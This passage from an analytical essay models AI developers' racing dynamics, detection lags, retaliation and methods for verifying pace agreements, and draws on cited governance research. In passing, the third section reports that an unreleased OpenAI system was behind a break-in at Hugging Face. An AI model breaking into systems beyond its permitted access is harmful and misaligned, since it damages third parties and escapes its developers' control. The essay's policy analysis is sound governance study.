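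The less dangerous racing is, the more quickly developers must be able to catch each other racing. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can continue with a lag of up to about 0.61 units. At 0.6, the limit is about 0.09, and above the upper cutoff there is no limit.

These units don't translate directly into months, because nobody has fitted the model to the AI industry, but the secret lead can be measured by its effect on profits. After 0.61 units, the lead raises the cheat's profits 84 percent above what they would be at its rival's level of capability, and after 0.09 units, it raises them 9 percent. So at the lower hazard, developers would have to discover cheating before it raised the cheat's profits by even a tenth.

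With full visibility, high risk rules out perpetual racing, but with any lag, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every level of risk. If two firms are level and both racing, one that slows down alone doesn't lower the risk, because its rival keeps pushing ahead. Part of the difference between the two cases may arise because the full-visibility results use a stricter definition of equilibrium. Still, even firms with no temptation to cheat may need information about each other to stop racing.

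Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on progress inside a company, though such evaluators now mainly assess safety. The model also leaves out the danger from unreleased AI systems, yet an unreleased OpenAI system was behind the break-in at Hugging Face. If secret progress can itself cause a disaster, cheating is riskier for the company that cheats, but its rivals may find out too late to protect themselves.

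### Waiting for the other to stop

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished two months earlier, covers the case where a firm that stops can't restart. Its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. Neither firm can punish the other by returning to the race, so each only has to decide whether it is worth stopping first.

In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, and it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, development cannot go past the point where a firm would no longer find further progress worth the risk if its rival stood still. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops there, the other will see it and stop too.

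Delay can make this reasoning fail even for firms that don't want to exploit each other. Suppose the profit function and discount rate are the same as before, and the hazard is a constant 2.5 for as long as either firm keeps developing. Stopping together is then worth 0.333 to each firm, continuing alone 0.286 and racing forever 0.222, so R is greater than both T and P. But a firm that stopped without the other noticing would get only 0.154.

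If a developer stops first and its rival takes 0.25 units of time on average to notice, stopping is exactly as good for it as racing forever. Stopping first is better if the average delay is shorter. If the delay is longer, both developers can keep racing until a disaster happens, because each expects the other to continue.

Once detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. The first to stop faces a period in which its rival keeps racing, unaware that it has stopped. A firm that waits avoids this and can stop as soon as it confirms that its rival has. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under one further condition on late payoffs, the firms overshoot the safe stopping point by at most an amount proportional to the average detection delay.

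The model then lets each firm suspect that its rival will never stop racing. When trust is low, every equilibrium leads to disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could delay a slowdown unless the developers also agreed on a date for stopping together. Better monitoring reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation, so a firm that would have stopped at once may let its rival go first. If detection becomes faster still, stopping immediately becomes stable again.

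### Retaliation before the finish

In both of these models, the firms can keep developing until disaster strikes, so no firm wins for good by getting ahead. RAND's model, by contrast, ends when someone builds AGI. In the round-by-round version, where each state keeps the same pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable in the earlier example only if the cost of catastrophe, *c*, exceeds 6.1.

Abraham and colleagues also consider states that can react. Both restrain until one of them races, and from the next round on, both race for good. Game theorists call this a "grim trigger". A cheat then has the field to itself for one round only. If mutual racing earns as much per round as mutual restraint does, restraint is stable when

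*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) + *pe*.

As before, (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is the value of speed, 1.6 in this example, and *e* is a lone racer's extra earnings per round, 0.5. The new term, *p*, is the chance that a round passes without AGI. If nine rounds are expected before AGI, *p* is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.16 + 0.45 = 0.61, exactly a tenth of the earlier figure.

The same calculation gives the threshold when a rival takes longer to respond. The last column assumes a catastrophe that costs 20.

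| Rounds of racing before the rival responds | Restraint is stable if *c* exceeds | Probability of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 8% |
| 5 | 2.50 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.97 | 20% |
| Never | 6.10 | Just over 30% |

Prompt detection can thus make restraint stable even when the danger would otherwise be far too low to sustain it. But retaliation punishes a cheat only if the cheat dislikes the race that follows. Suppose mutual racing earns each side 0.2 more per round than mutual restraint, perhaps because better models attract more customers. Then *c* has to exceed 2.23, a risk of 11 percent, for restraint to be stable, even if the rival responds after one round. If mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing, patient players may keep to it even without much fear of catastrophe.

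Retaliation also becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, retaliation only halves the threshold, from 2.1 to 1.05, because a developer that cheats may win before its rival can respond. If automated research speeds up progress, it should therefore also weaken retaliation, unless developers can detect cheating faster too.

### What developers can check today

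The facts a developer needs to check depend on the agreement it has made. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief in which the UN's Scientific Advisory Board says outsiders should be able to confirm how a company trained a system, what the system can do and whether the company tested it properly. For an agreement about pace, confirming how the company trained the system matters most.

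*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Checkers have to confirm that what a developer declares about its chip use is true, and that it has no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or at hidden sites. The study covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and it describes six "layers" of verification that could each provide evidence separately.

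| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on chips | Record what the chips do, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and insecure existing chips |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and reruns | Compare power use and repeated calculations with declared uses | Needs sensors and separate trusted computers |
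| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistencies | Some staff may lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence by human and technical means | Others find it hard to confirm |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers could provide more detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to evade them until they receive substantial research and investment. Engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

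The available methods may still be good enough for some agreements. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret racer in time. If they worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66 percent. In the running dilemma, that would create an assurance game with a trust threshold of about 41 percent. But loyal staff could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If those two always failed together, the combined chance would fall to 51 percent and the threshold would rise to 65 percent.

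Large data centres are hard to hide, but seeing one doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. A developer could use the same chips to serve customers, test a model for safety or train its successor. Amodei's 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones would be especially hard to check from outside, since the work it forbids could run on the same machines as the work it allows. An inspector would need access to the company's records, or to staff who knew what was happening.

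*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computation in a training run as a stand-in for danger. Approving or rejecting a system based on its safety would be better, but researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough. A limit on computation is easier to check but is a weaker guide to the pace of progress, because a developer that finds more efficient methods can progress faster without exceeding it. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that verifying a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule achieves its purpose.

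Most of this research assumes that the cheater is a state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers agreements between countries and uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust, according to IAPS's summary of the report. Companies should be easier to check, because they have less power than a government to silence an employee and a court can order them to hand over records. Two American developers could probably verify each other's restraint before the United States and China could, if antitrust law allowed it.

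### What openness costs

A company could prove that it has stopped a training run by letting competitors inspect its work, but they would also learn how it trains its models. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think a similar problem explains why arms control is so rare. As Katzke and Futerman recount their argument, checks must reveal enough to establish trust without revealing so much that they expose a state to attack. A state may prefer an expensive arms race to an agreement that would make it vulnerable.

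Openness can also increase the temptation to cheat. If a developer in the running dilemma can copy its rival's methods during an inspection, it might get 6 instead of 5 from racing alone. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint only if checks caught cheating more than half the time, rather than more than a third. And if exposing its secrets reduced a developer's payoff by more than 2, the difference between mutual restraint and mutual racing, it would rather race than allow inspections.

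In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argues that verification is easiest when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need unusually large data centres, which satellites can detect, and states could keep military systems out of the buildings they opened to inspectors. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

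Katzke and Futerman's case is weaker for companies than for states. The leading developers train new models alongside the products they sell, and often want the same research for both, so a competitor inspecting a suspected superintelligence project would also see much of the ordinary business. Katzke and Futerman also think states would accept some leaks because they value mutual restraint so highly, but a developer that feared catastrophe less would accept fewer.

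A trusted intermediary could let developers check on each other while exposing fewer secrets. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack's team works, an ideal scheme would let one party confirm that another was following the rules while both kept their most important secrets. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a partial precedent, because Anthropic lets the evaluators see far more than they are allowed to publish. An evaluator with similar access could confirm each month that a company had kept to an agreed pace, without revealing anything else.

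Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests that new tools could make such assurances credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Until those tools exist, developers have to trust the people who do the checking. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power, and recommend limiting it to very large uses of computing.

### Where penalties are still needed

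Checking is enough if developers have no temptation to race and learn of a breach before it does them much harm. If they are tempted, a breach must also bring retaliation soon enough to take away most of what the cheat would gain. Katzke and Futerman consider formal enforcement of a superintelligence treaty largely unnecessary, because rational states would have no reason to break it if they had even limited trust in each other.

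They are replying to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yet they also suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Here they concede part of Yudkowsky's point, because a state that holds back for fear that its rivals will attack its data centres is keeping to the agreement to avoid a penalty. Companies can't make that threat against each other, so an agreement among them would need another source of penalties.

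Committed racers are the clearest case for penalties. Suppose a developer gets 5 from racing alone, 4.5 from mutual racing and 4 from mutual restraint. The threat of retaliation would not deter it, because it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Checks would reveal that it was racing but would not stop it. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make restraint its best reply to restraint.

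Fewer developers are committed to racing than one-shot games suggest. When developers in a prisoner's dilemma can see and respond to each other's moves, many would hold back to avoid a race. A penalty is still needed to restrain only those that would rather everyone raced than everyone held back, or that expect to win before anyone can respond.

Slow detection is another reason for penalties, because a developer that cheats keeps the lead it builds before its rivals respond. At a hazard of 0.6 and a lag of one unit, secret racing is worth 0.465 and pacing 0.400. A penalty of 0.065, about 16 percent of the value of pacing, would remove the advantage. The penalty would have to be larger if inspectors missed some cheating, so enforcement also needs verification.

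Even a severe penalty does little to deter a developer that expects one secret training run to give it a permanent lead. It might expect to be too powerful to punish by the time anyone found out, and if the run ended in catastrophe, nobody would be left to enforce the penalty. Only a limit that takes effect beforehand could stop it, such as chips that can't take part in a very large run without permission. Some of the chip features that Baker and colleagues discuss could both reveal violations and prevent them. They recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action, because a party with sole control could shut down a rival that had kept its word.
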